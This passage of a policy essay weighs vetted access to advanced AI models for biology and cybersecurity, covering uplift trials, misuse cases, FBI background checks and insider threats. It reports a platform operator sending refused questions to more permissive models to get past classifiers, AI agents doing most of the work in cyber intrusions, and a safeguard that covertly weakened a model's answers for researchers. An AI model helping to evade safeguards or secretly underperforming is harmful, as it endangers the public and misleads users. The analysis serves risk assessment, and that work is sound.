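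Carter and Butchello feared that such checks would turn away laboratories in poorer countries, but one of those laboratories may be the first to see a new disease. Esvelt wants communities at high risk of animal-to-human infections to be able to sequence a new pathogen within a day of detecting an epidemic. If those communities cannot get the best tools, everyone is less protected. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest lifting restrictions during an outbreak. This would help with pathogen data, but scientists also need time to learn a tool before the emergency.

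Another objection is that private companies decide which work is legitimate. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert criticised a safeguard that weakened Fable for AI researchers without telling them. He objected that it misled users, and thought it reflected Anthropic's judgement about what its customers should be doing. Anthropic changed course after the criticism. Users may never notice a deliberately worse answer, which makes it harder to dispute than an open refusal.

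Governments could decide who gets access instead, but they can also choose badly. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic took the model down. By early July, the government had allowed its release again, according to *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026). A rule based on nationality excludes most of the world's scientists and defenders, and nationality is very weak evidence of what any of them intend.

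Vetting also reduces people's privacy. A log that ties a name to sensitive work is a serious risk for, say, someone who looks for flaws in a government's surveillance software. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest watching for odd patterns, such as large downloads in the week before an employee leaves, which does not require reading the content. But their list of possible tools includes recognising people by how they type and move the cursor, which takes months of tracking. The best reply to this objection is that few people need to be checked, as Wybitul's rough estimate suggested.

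### The claim that it is available anyway

Critics also argue that vetting is pointless because people can get the same help elsewhere. The biologist expects Chinese models to match any restricted American model in less than a year. Marshall and colleagues found that the most permissive model they tested, which was open-weight, answered 379 of the 398 questions that they think models should refuse to answer for the general public. Using six models together raised the total only to 388.

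But Marshall and colleagues counted any substantive answer, correct or not, so their figures are an upper limit on the useful information. A weaker model may answer every question and still fail to help with a difficult project. So the number of questions an open model will answer matters less than how long the best restricted models stay ahead and what defenders do in that time.

The claim also weakens the complaint about exclusion, because a scientist whom a company turns away loses little if free models are just as good. Exclusion does real damage if the restricted model is much better, but then the restriction also keeps something valuable from attackers.

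Free alternatives are an even bigger problem for withholding from everyone. A developer that removes dangerous knowledge is certain to lose its benefits, but gains little safety if a competitor publishes a model that has it. Marshall and colleagues therefore want all developers to adopt a common minimum. Esvelt's treaty needed less cooperation, because evidence of a pandemic-capable virus is easy to fake, so others would doubt a rogue group's claims until someone independent had checked them. But anyone can download an open-weight model and test what it can do.

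### The questions on which the views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much everyday benefit to give up for a lower chance of catastrophe. Much of it depends on facts:

1. **Are the dangerous users novices or trained people?** Vetting can easily turn away novices. Trained people are more likely to qualify, so the case for withholding from everyone is stronger if they are the main danger.
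2. **Do background checks catch the people who go on to cause harm?** If they rarely do, vetted access has to rely on small numbers, deterrence and monitoring.
3. **Can outsiders get in with false or stolen credentials?** If this is easy, honest users bear the cost of the checks while attackers get around them.
4. **How did earlier restricted programmes hold up?** Esvelt expects secrets to leak eventually, and the record of other programmes can show how often and how badly they do.
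5. **Do trained users cause accidents?** A check on identity and purpose does not stop a well-meaning scientist from making a mistake.
6. **How well do experts judge the risks of their own work?** Vetted access leaves many decisions to approved users, and when many people decide independently, one bad judgement can be enough.
7. **Does a head start for approved users help before the capability spreads?** If defenders can use the time well, vetted access may be worth having even if it only delays attackers. If they cannot, both rival views look stronger.

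## Are the dangerous users novices or trained people?

Vetting turns away amateurs more easily than trained people, so its value depends on which of them AI models make more dangerous.

Anthropic assesses the risks from novices and experts separately. Its novice threat model covers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who use AI to make and deploy a known chemical or biological weapon. Its expert threat model covers a well-resourced team that uses AI to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5 as capable enough to help the novices, but judges that it falls short of the threshold for experts.

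Anthropic has narrowed that threshold. In April 2026, it defined the threshold as significant help to threat actors such as expert-backed teams. It conceded that this definition, read literally, covered many existing models, because they make such people more productive in general. By June, a model met the threshold only if it could replace the scarce specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not do this but could "likely accelerate well-resourced expert teams" and materially raise their chances of success. So a model can fall below the expert threshold and still make trained people more dangerous.

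### Who has carried out biological attacks

*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (2001), by W. Seth Carus, lists more than 270 alleged cases of biological crime and terrorism from the twentieth century. Many were threats or hoaxes, but many of the people who did make others ill had medical or laboratory training. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in restaurant salad bars in Oregon, making 751 people ill. A nurse ran the work, and the group bought the bacteria from a commercial supplier through its own medical laboratory. A check on customers might well have approved the purchase. In 1996, a laboratory worker at a Dallas hospital infected twelve colleagues with contaminated pastries. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from Bruce Ivins, an army anthrax researcher.

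Training does not guarantee a successful attack. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, several years and a biological weapons programme led by Seiichi Endo, who had studied virology as a graduate student. It tried repeatedly to spread botulinum toxin, with no known victims. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but the strain resembled one used in animal vaccines, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. The cult's chemists, however, made the nerve agent sarin, which killed about twenty people in attacks in 1994 and 1995.

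Endo's group at Aum had staff, equipment and the will to kill. What it lacked was mostly sound judgement about biology, so a model that could spot its mistakes might have helped it more than it would help an amateur with no laboratory. Biology is hard, but Aum's failure is therefore less reassuring than it is sometimes taken to be.

The historical record of attacks is weak evidence of what novices will do, because until recently they had no help from AI. If untrained people rarely succeeded because they lacked the skill, the record mainly shows who was able to attack, and a model that supplied the skill could change who is able to. The record also leaves out anyone the authorities never caught or noticed.

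### How much novices gain

The fear that models would supply the skill grew in April 2025 with the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, built with 57 virologists. It has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, chosen to be hard to answer with a web search. OpenAI's model o3 did better than 95% of the virologists who answered questions from their own specialities, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025).

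The best model in the original study answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, against about 22% for the virologists. Models have since moved further ahead, and in September 2026 Anthropic reported 58% for Mythos 5.1 on an updated version of the test. There is now little doubt that models can answer such questions better than most specialists, but it is still unclear what a person can do with the answers.

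The AI Frontiers commentary argued that only a few hundred virologists from top programmes had these skills and none had been inclined to start a pandemic, but that AI models could give the same skills to hundreds of millions of people. It recommended vetted access as the remedy.

Novices could be the larger danger even if they remain bad at biology. Esvelt estimates that about 30,000 people could build a virus from its genome. Suppose that 100 million untrained people can use a model, which is about 3,300 novices for every trained person. If people in both groups are equally likely to want to attack, novices are the larger danger once a novice's chance of success exceeds about 1/3,300 of a trained person's. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether a novice's chance is low or practically zero.

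Novices gain a lot from AI on work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments difficult problems from eight sets of questions and tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models of mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

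The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Anthropic found a similar effect on written plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such trials, reports an uplift of 2.53 times with Claude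 Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4.

Novices gain far less from AI in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. One randomly assigned group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, and the other had only the internet.

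Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core steps, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but this gap fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked at higher rates. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

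This is the best evidence that novices are not yet the main danger, but it is less reassuring than the headline result suggests. Five people with hardly any experience completed the core steps using ordinary websites, so a novice's chance of doing this kind of work is low but well above zero. However, they had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of available materials, which a lone attacker would have to find without attracting attention. They also did not have to choose a dangerous agent, produce it in quantity or release it. An attacker would need to succeed at all of these stages, and even a large improvement at one helps little if they fail at the next.

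The models in the trial are also more than a year old. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a later analysis, which argues that hands-on skill is less of an obstacle than people assume and that current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a known virus. A novice may still be unable to follow correct instructions, but the AI group was held back partly by wrong ones.

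*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports the largest recent trial. It randomly assigned 527 teams playing attackers to three groups, and 67 experts graded the results without knowing the teams' groups. By contrast with the earlier evidence, the help from AI stayed below the study's threshold for concern overall. For radiological weapons, it slightly exceeded the threshold, and biology was the area of least concern.

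### How much trained people gain

Anthropic's trials with trained people have tested written plans. Most participants were biologists with doctorates but no experience of weapons or biodefence. In one trial, Anthropic asked such biologists to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult but already published virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the older Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet, but even the best protocol contained two fatal errors.

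In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack, and graders found no plan that was both likely to work and greatly improved by the model. Specialists in virology or weapons defence, by contrast, consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the model strengthened abilities people already had.

Later models narrowed the gap between specialists and other biologists. Anthropic paired each of six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, with a person skilled in using AI, and asked each pair to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three non-specialist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The pairs had 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

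Six pairs is a very small sample, and no group did the task without the model. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. The specialists' remaining advantage was noticing problems the model had missed.

The rest of Anthropic's testing shows the same pattern. Mythos 5.1 offered overly optimistic plans, presented guesses as firm figures and made errors of scale. Users who knew how to challenge it caught these mistakes, while others carried them forward. In the tests of Mythos 5, users with more expertise also got more help from the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

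If that is right, the people whose abilities grow most are competent scientists working outside their own field, rather than amateurs or leading specialists. Endo fitted this description in some respects. Vetting is poorly suited to stopping such people, because they have real degrees, employers and reasons for asking. Many of the people the programmes are meant to help are also scientists of this kind, so a developer that excluded them would lose much of the benefit.

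States already employ specialists, so *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* expects AI to improve their abilities by a smaller proportion, but a small improvement matters more when a government can combine it with good laboratories and secret data. States may also not need approval to get access. Anthropic thinks that a highly capable state that tried hard would have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model's files, though it did not believe that any state was making this a priority.

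### Five groups of scientists who used Claude

Trials show what people could do with a model, but not who tries to use one. In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of worrying biological research on its platform. It knew of no other private company that had released such evidence. The users in all five cases were working scientists, and several of the projects had ties to state programmes or laboratories. The users had got around Anthropic's ban on access from certain countries. None of them used a Fable or Mythos model.

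| Research | What the classifiers did | Help that Claude gave |
|---|---|---|
| Making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | Blocked the original requests | Later, editorial help with the research papers |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models | Mostly clerical help with data, ideas and study design |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | Let it through | A complete grant application in about an hour |
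| Venom compounds that could become painkillers or paralysing agents | Let nearly all of it through | A catalogue of compounds and software for improving them |
| Redesigning various toxins | Let nearly all of it through | Computer-based design work and progress reports |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further. The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. When Claude refused a question, the platform sent it to a competitor's model.

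After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned and changed the software to send sensitive biology questions straight to more permissive models. The operator also added a test that failed if one of these questions reached Claude. The classifier had worked, but the researchers could still get answers from other models. The chikungunya project also continued, and Claude helped edit its papers, which now described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

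The bird flu researcher worked from a credible institution but used an anonymous email account and American servers. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals and causes severe disease. The plans were at an early stage, but the data suggested the group probably had samples of the virus. Classifiers blocked this subject on stronger models, so the researcher had to use Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, neither of which can do biology at an expert level. Anthropic judged that the help was limited, and much less than a stronger model would have given.

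The orthopoxvirus application concerned a state-associated laboratory that works with live viruses. It came through a reseller relay, a service that passes on requests from hidden customers. One customer had Opus 5 write the application's central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The classifier did not block the request because the stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing a gene. But knowing which genes let a virus defeat the immune system is just as useful to someone who wants to keep or strengthen that ability.

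The venom project, part of a state-supported programme, aimed to develop painkillers and antidepressants. Its catalogue also included paralysing compounds, some derived from export-controlled toxins. In the last case, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to describe some of them vaguely in the quarterly reports. Neither project met much resistance, because both involved new compounds rather than known weapons.

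The published evidence does not prove that anyone meant to build a weapon. A scientist in a banned country may hide simply because there is no other way to use the model. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm or treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz about the chikungunya case. Andrew Weber went further in the same article and described the findings as examples of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI, which may be true of some cases.

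Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse.

These findings cannot show whether trained people outnumber novices among dangerous users, because Anthropic published its most notable cases and a search of state institutions will mostly find professional scientists. An amateur who openly asks for a weapon gets a refusal and is unlikely to become a case study. A scientist with harmful plans in a country where the models are allowed has no regional ban to evade, so investigators have one less reason to look. The cases do show that some trained scientists want these models enough to break the rules to use them, and that a classifier built to stop novices lets much of their work through.

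Vetters might have refused all five applicants because of where they worked, but they would have had much less reason to refuse a scientist with the same project at a university in an approved country. If the main worry is a foreign weapons programme, checking location and institution has some value, provided that applicants cannot hide either. If the worry is what a trained person might do with the results, vetters have to judge the project itself, and Anthropic could not determine the purpose of these projects even after reading the users' messages.

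### Unskilled attackers in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has no equivalent of the laboratory work that stopped most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial. An attacker can have an AI system write a program, run it and correct it until it works. In the same September report, Anthropic concluded that attackers no longer need to be highly skilled to carry out sophisticated attacks. Several criminals, a state espionage operator and an activist with stolen access keys had each run campaigns against many victims that, according to Anthropic, would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

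Some of the criminals were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one intrusion, they took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. In another, an attacker went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

Anthropic's examples show small groups doing the work of large ones more clearly than they show beginners becoming experts. One suspected affiliate set up a system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys, which suggests some experience. But the same person left passwords and a server address exposed, which suggests that experience was limited. Anthropic's investigators can no longer infer an attacker's skill from the quality of an attack, so it is hard to say how many of these people were novices.

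Keeping unskilled people out therefore reduces risk more in cybersecurity than in biology, because in cybersecurity they can use a model's help to do damage within hours. But all these attackers used publicly available Claude models. Restricting the strongest models denies them only the capability those models add, and they had already done serious harm without it.

Vetting also has to screen out criminals who look like professionals. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. A recent credit for reporting a flaw can help a testing firm qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access, so a capable criminal could build the kind of record that reviewers look for.

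## Do background checks catch the people who go on to cause harm?

A background check can find people who already have a disqualifying record. The insiders in the best-known cases from biology and cybersecurity apparently either had no such record or had shown warning signs that nobody followed up on.

The closest precedent for vetting AI users is the FBI's check on people who work with select agents. These are pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax, Ebola and ricin, that US law allows only registered laboratories and people who have passed the check to handle. Someone who passes gets access to material that could kill many people and then works mainly under an employer's supervision, as approved users of restricted AI models do.

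### The FBI check on people who handle dangerous pathogens

Before Congress required background checks in 2002, fewer than half of American laboratories ran them on staff who handled select agents. Fewer than one in five state and university laboratories did.

Each laboratory submits the names of everyone who needs access. Each person fills in a form, which the laboratory sends to the FBI with their fingerprints, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*. The FBI searches its records and other agencies' databases for any of the legal grounds for refusing access.

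By December 2004, the FBI had completed 12,982 cases, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005). It cleared 11,830 people, closed 1,080 withdrawn applications, and restricted 72 people, barring them from access to select agents. Those 72 were about 0.6% of the people it either cleared or restricted. The rate has stayed low. In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the scheme, granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and denied 18 people. It had 8,902 approved people at the end of that year.

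| Reason for refusal | Up to December 2004 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction for a serious crime | 53 | 6 |
| Unlawful immigration status | 7 | 7 |
| Fugitive from justice | 4 | 0 |
| Formal ruling of mental incapacity | 3 | 1 |
| Unlawful drug use | 2 | 3 |
| Under indictment | 2 | 1 |
| Agent of a foreign power | 1 | 0 |
| Dishonourable discharge from the military | 1 | 0 |
| Terrorism | 0 | 0 |
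| People refused | 72 | 18 |

Some people in the earlier group were refused for more than one reason. In both periods, most refusals were for criminal convictions or immigration status. In its first 20 months, the check found one agent of a foreign power and no terrorists.

These results reflect what the FBI looks for. It searches criminal and court records, its own case files, immigration data, terrorist watch lists and a government database of veterans' mental health information. The version of the check that the DOJ Office of the Inspector General examined did not include an interview, a credit report, references or a call to a former employer, all of which are part of a Top Secret clearance investigation. The FBI, however, searched some terrorism and immigration databases that clearance investigators did not routinely use. When the Defense Department asked to exempt 400 employees who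 already had clearances, the FBI refused because the law did not allow it.

Nearly all the grounds for refusal are facts already in official records. A scientist who has never been in trouble will pass, whatever they intend to do. Mental illness counts only if it led to a formal ruling or an involuntary commitment, so years of outpatient treatment would not show up.

AI companies require less than the FBI's check, since they leave background checks to the applicant's employer. If the FBI's check misses people who go on to cause harm, the companies' vetting is probably at least as likely to miss them.

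### Why so few people fail

A refusal rate of about half a percent could mean that the check works very well or that it hardly works at all.

Background checks may deter people from applying. The grounds for refusal are public, so a scientist with a felony conviction can see that applying is pointless, and a laboratory has little reason to nominate them. Applicants withdrew 1,080 applications, fifteen times the number refused. Some may have withdrawn because they expected to fail, and others because they changed jobs or projects. The inspector general does not say how many withdrew for each reason.

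Another possibility is that almost none of the applicants were dangerous, in which case even a perfect check would turn away very few. People with serious criminal records rarely go on to work in high-security laboratories, and employers have usually screened applicants before the FBI checks them.

The refusal rate may instead be low because the check misses people who go on to cause harm. The rate would be just as low if dozens of approved scientists were planning attacks but had clean records.

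We can't tell from the number of refusals which explanation is right. Records of what approved people did afterwards would be more useful. The Federal Select Agent Program reports that, since it began in 2003, work with select agents in its laboratories has caused no illness or death among the general public. If about 9,000 people had access in a typical year, they had accumulated roughly 200,000 person-years of access by the end of 2024 without a known attack. A common statistical rule for events that have not yet happened puts the highest plausible rate at three divided by the time observed, which here is about one attack per 66,000 person-years.

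Even a risk that small would mean about one attack every seven years among 9,000 people. The record is good evidence that approved scientists seldom attack anyone. But it is too short to show that the risk is acceptable when a single attack could start a pandemic. It also doesn't show that the check is the reason attacks are rare, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without it.

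Accounts of known insiders cover only people who got through the checks. If a check had stopped a future attacker, there would be no attack to describe. These accounts can therefore show how checks fail, but not how often.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

The most important of these cases is also disputed. In autumn 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Twenty-two people developed anthrax, and five died. In 2010, the Justice Department closed the investigation and concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had planned and carried out the attacks alone.

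Ivins never stood trial. He died of an overdose in July 2008, after learning that prosecutors planned to charge him. The scientific evidence against him is also weaker than prosecutors suggested. The FBI requested an independent review of its methods, and the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Genetic test results were consistent with the spores coming from a flask of anthrax that Ivins controlled, but they did not rule out other sources. The review took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

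The FBI replied that its case had rested on the whole investigation, not only the science, according to KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011). The US Government Accountability Office later also raised doubts. PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* quotes Ivins's lawyer as wishing there had been a trial.

A separate panel of nine members, mainly psychiatrists, studied Ivins's psychiatric records for lessons about vetting. A federal judge authorised the panel at the Justice Department's request. The panel concluded that Ivins already had a long history of diagnosable mental illness when the laboratory hired him in 1980, and that this history would have disqualified him from a clearance, and so from access to anthrax, if the Army had known about it.

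According to CBS News' *Panel*, the Army did not know about Ivins's problems because its system relied on him to report them. He left his psychiatric history off his annual medical forms but named a psychiatrist on other forms. The panel found that he had revealed a dangerous side to her about a year before he was hired. Background investigators never interviewed her or read her records, although Ivins had signed several waivers that would have let them. Colleagues also failed to report him, although many saw him deteriorate in his last months at the laboratory, when he once came in with a black eye from a drunken fall.

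The military granted Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the anthrax attacks, and did not require periodic reinvestigation until 2009, a year after his death. He kept his access to the anthrax strain used in the letters until November 2007, after the FBI raided his house, so the select agent rules must have covered him for about four years. The law made no exception for Army staff with clearances, so the man the FBI would later name as the attacker presumably passed the FBI's own check under those rules.

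According to NPR's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011), the panel said the attacks could have been anticipated and prevented. That is probably too confident, because its members read the records after the FBI had publicly named Ivins, and warning signs look clearer to people who know the outcome. Many people have psychiatric histories, and almost none of them attack anyone. A rule barring them all would deprive laboratories of good scientists and might discourage other scientists from getting treatment.

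None of the panel's members believes that a bioterrorist profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). But the panel thought Ivins was driven by revenge and a desire for personal and professional recognition, The Washington Times (2011) reported. No database lists such motives, and a background investigator could learn of them only from people who knew him well.

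Vetting failed whether or not Ivins sent the letters. According to the panel, he should never have had access to anthrax, yet he worked at the laboratory for 27 years before anyone took that access away. If he was innocent and the spores did come from his flask, another insider may have been responsible. Before naming Ivins, the FBI had ruled out as many as 419 people who could have had access to the flask or to spores he had shared (Gordon and Engelberg, 2011, *Secret Reports*).

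AI companies also rely heavily on what applicants and employers report about themselves. The companies check some documents, but the Army also had documents, and nobody called the psychiatrist named in them.

Institutions also tend to choose scientists for qualities other than trustworthiness. *Insider Threat Awareness*, a 2019 talk for laboratory officials by So, an FBI specialist in biological threats, compared the criteria for choosing a scientist with those for choosing a babysitter. The scientist's list included publications, technical competence and determination, while the babysitter's included trustworthiness, stability and good judgement. Programmes that ask AI users for publications, certificates and client references mostly check for the qualities on the scientist's list.

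### Alleged sabotage at Fort Detrick

A second case at Fort Detrick, unrelated to terrorism, occurred in March 2025 at the Integrated Research Facility, a National Institutes of Health (NIH) laboratory that studies Ebola and other deadly viruses. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said that a contractor had deliberately cut a hole in a colleague's protective suit during a personal dispute, according to Attkisson (2025), in *NIH Halts Operations at US Biolab After Shocking Sabotage Incident*.

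An unnamed health official told Fox News about a lovers' quarrel between researchers, and said that the one responsible had since been fired and that the facility's director had not reported the incident promptly. The government stopped research there at the end of April, about seven weeks after the incident. A year later, three members of Congress were still asking what the FBI had found, in a letter published by Senator Van Hollen's office (2026). The public account therefore rests on statements by officials, one of them anonymous, and no court has tested it.

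If the account is right, a worker in one of the world's most secure kinds of laboratory was willing to expose a colleague to a deadly virus over a private quarrel. Anyone with access to Ebola there would have needed to pass the FBI check, but a check at the time of hiring could not have found a motive that arose later.

Approval for an AI programme can last for years, and in that time a person may fall into debt, lose a job, quarrel with an employer or come to hold extreme views. A harmless applicant can therefore become a dangerous user even if the original decision was correct.

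### Trusted insiders in cybersecurity

Two recent American prosecutions show the same problem among security professionals, the people for whom the cyber access programmes exist.

Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the US government and a few close allies. In October 2025, he pleaded guilty in federal court to stealing trade secrets. Over about three years, he had taken at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker who promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million. In February 2026, the court sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

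The other case involved people who worked for victims of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until someone pays. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the security company Sygnia, and Kevin Martin worked at DigitalMint, where he negotiated with ransomware gangs for victims. With a third man, they attacked several American companies in 2023 using ALPHV/BlackCat, ransomware whose developers let others use it for a share of the proceeds. One victim paid about $1.2 million. Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025 to conspiring to commit extortion.

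All three men had the background that a cyber programme looks for. Anthropic's Defense Access tier is meant to support work such as incident response, and Williams ran the kind of team that might apply for the tiers above it. The men would have passed identity checks, and a check for terrorism or foreign allegiance would probably have found nothing, because they acted for money.

The threat of prison also failed to deter these men, who knew better than almost anyone how investigators trace attacks and payments. The threat was real, since they did get caught, but Williams's thefts had gone on for about three years by then.

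The two prosecutions show that a senior position at a respected company is weak evidence that a person can be trusted. They also suggest that greed is a bigger risk for cyber programmes than for biology programmes, since a stolen exploit is easier to sell than a pathogen. Two cases cannot show what share of security professionals commit crimes, however. Many thousands of people do this work, and most presumably never misuse it.

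### The base-rate problem

Even a much better check, one that could detect bad intentions directly, would mostly flag innocent people, because would-be attackers are such a small share of the population being tested. This share is called the base rate.

In its 2003 study of the polygraph, or lie detector, the National Research Council imagined using a fairly accurate polygraph to test 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom were spies. Examiners can choose how suspicious a result has to be before someone fails.

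| | Set to catch most spies | Set to spare the innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the suspicious setting, 1,606 people fail, and only about one in 200 of them is a spy. The agency would have to dismiss or investigate a sixth of its staff, and would still miss two of the ten spies. With the lenient setting, only 41 people fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. Changing the setting reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a more accurate test would reduce both.

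Would-be mass murderers are probably rarer than the spies in this example. If one applicant in 10,000 planned an attack, the suspicious setting would have an 80% chance of stopping the attacker and would also turn away about 1,600 honest people. The identity documents and credentials that AI companies check are less informative about intent than this imaginary polygraph.

The example is less discouraging for AI programmes in one respect, because a wrong refusal does less harm. An employee who wrongly fails a security screening may lose a career, whereas a scientist who is wrongly refused an exemption can still use the ordinary model. A company can therefore justify refusing more people than a government agency can, though refusal is still a real problem for a virologist whose daily work sets off the filters.

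Companies can also check in stages. Suppose investigators look more closely at the 1,606 people who failed the suspicious setting, and this second step catches 80% of the remaining spies and wrongly fails 5% of the innocent. About six spies and 80 innocent people would then fail both steps, so one in 13 or 14 of those who failed would be a spy, compared with one in 200 after the first step. But the two steps together would miss nearly four of the ten spies. The improvement also depends on the second step using new information, because a reviewer who rereads the same application will tend to repeat the same mistakes.

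Screening can still be useful, but the base-rate problem means that nobody should expect an entry check to remove most of the risk from insiders without burdening honest applicants more than they would accept.

### What monitoring after approval adds

Supporters of vetted access can reply that the background check is only one safeguard. Laboratories and companies can also keep monitoring approved people, require a second person for dangerous steps and encourage colleagues to report concerns. This lets them judge people by what they do, which is better evidence of danger than their record when they applied, and notice changes that happen years after approval.

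The Army took this route after 2001. In 2002, outside investigators found that its laboratory at Fort Detrick let new staff work with deadly germs before their background checks were complete. One personnel database omitted 213 employees and still listed 80 who had left. The laboratory adopted a new security programme in 2003, and by 2011 people who entered its most secure rooms had to undergo regular medical, mental health and behavioural screening, Gordon and Engelberg report. Screening of this kind might well have caught problems that Ivins left off his forms, but he kept his access for about four years after the new programme began.

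Peer reporting has a mixed record. Colleagues are the people most likely to notice that someone is drinking, angry or in trouble, but they are also friends, and a report can end a career. The panel on Ivins blamed his colleagues' "complacency". At the Integrated Research Facility, the director was the one accused of delay. The select agent programme has about 230 registered organisations, but the government's confidential reporting lines for it received one report in 2024 and no more than five in any year since 2015. The lines are evidently not a major source of warnings, though people may be raising concerns with their own employers instead, or there may be little to report.

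Under a two-person rule, nobody can carry out a dangerous step alone. Such a rule would have made it harder for a lone insider to steal in secret or spend a night on unexplained work. It is weaker when people conspire, as Goldberg and Martin did with a third man, or when the second person does not understand what the first is doing. It also does not help if the second person is the target.

An AI company could apply the rule more strictly than a laboratory can. Its software could hold certain requests, such as one for a working exploit against a new target, until a named colleague approved them. This would slow urgent defensive work, so it makes most sense for the few requests that could do the most damage. It would not stop a team whose members all wanted the same harmful result, as might be the case in a state weapons laboratory.

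Registered laboratories reported no thefts in 2024, which might seem to be the strongest evidence for monitoring and inventory controls. They also reported nine losses, but one laboratory later found its missing material, and the Federal Select Agent Program attributed the other eight to record-keeping errors. Judicial Watch's *Records Reveal Safety Lapses, Violations at US Labs* reports no thefts and eight losses for 2018. Accidental releases, a separate problem from theft, are far more common.

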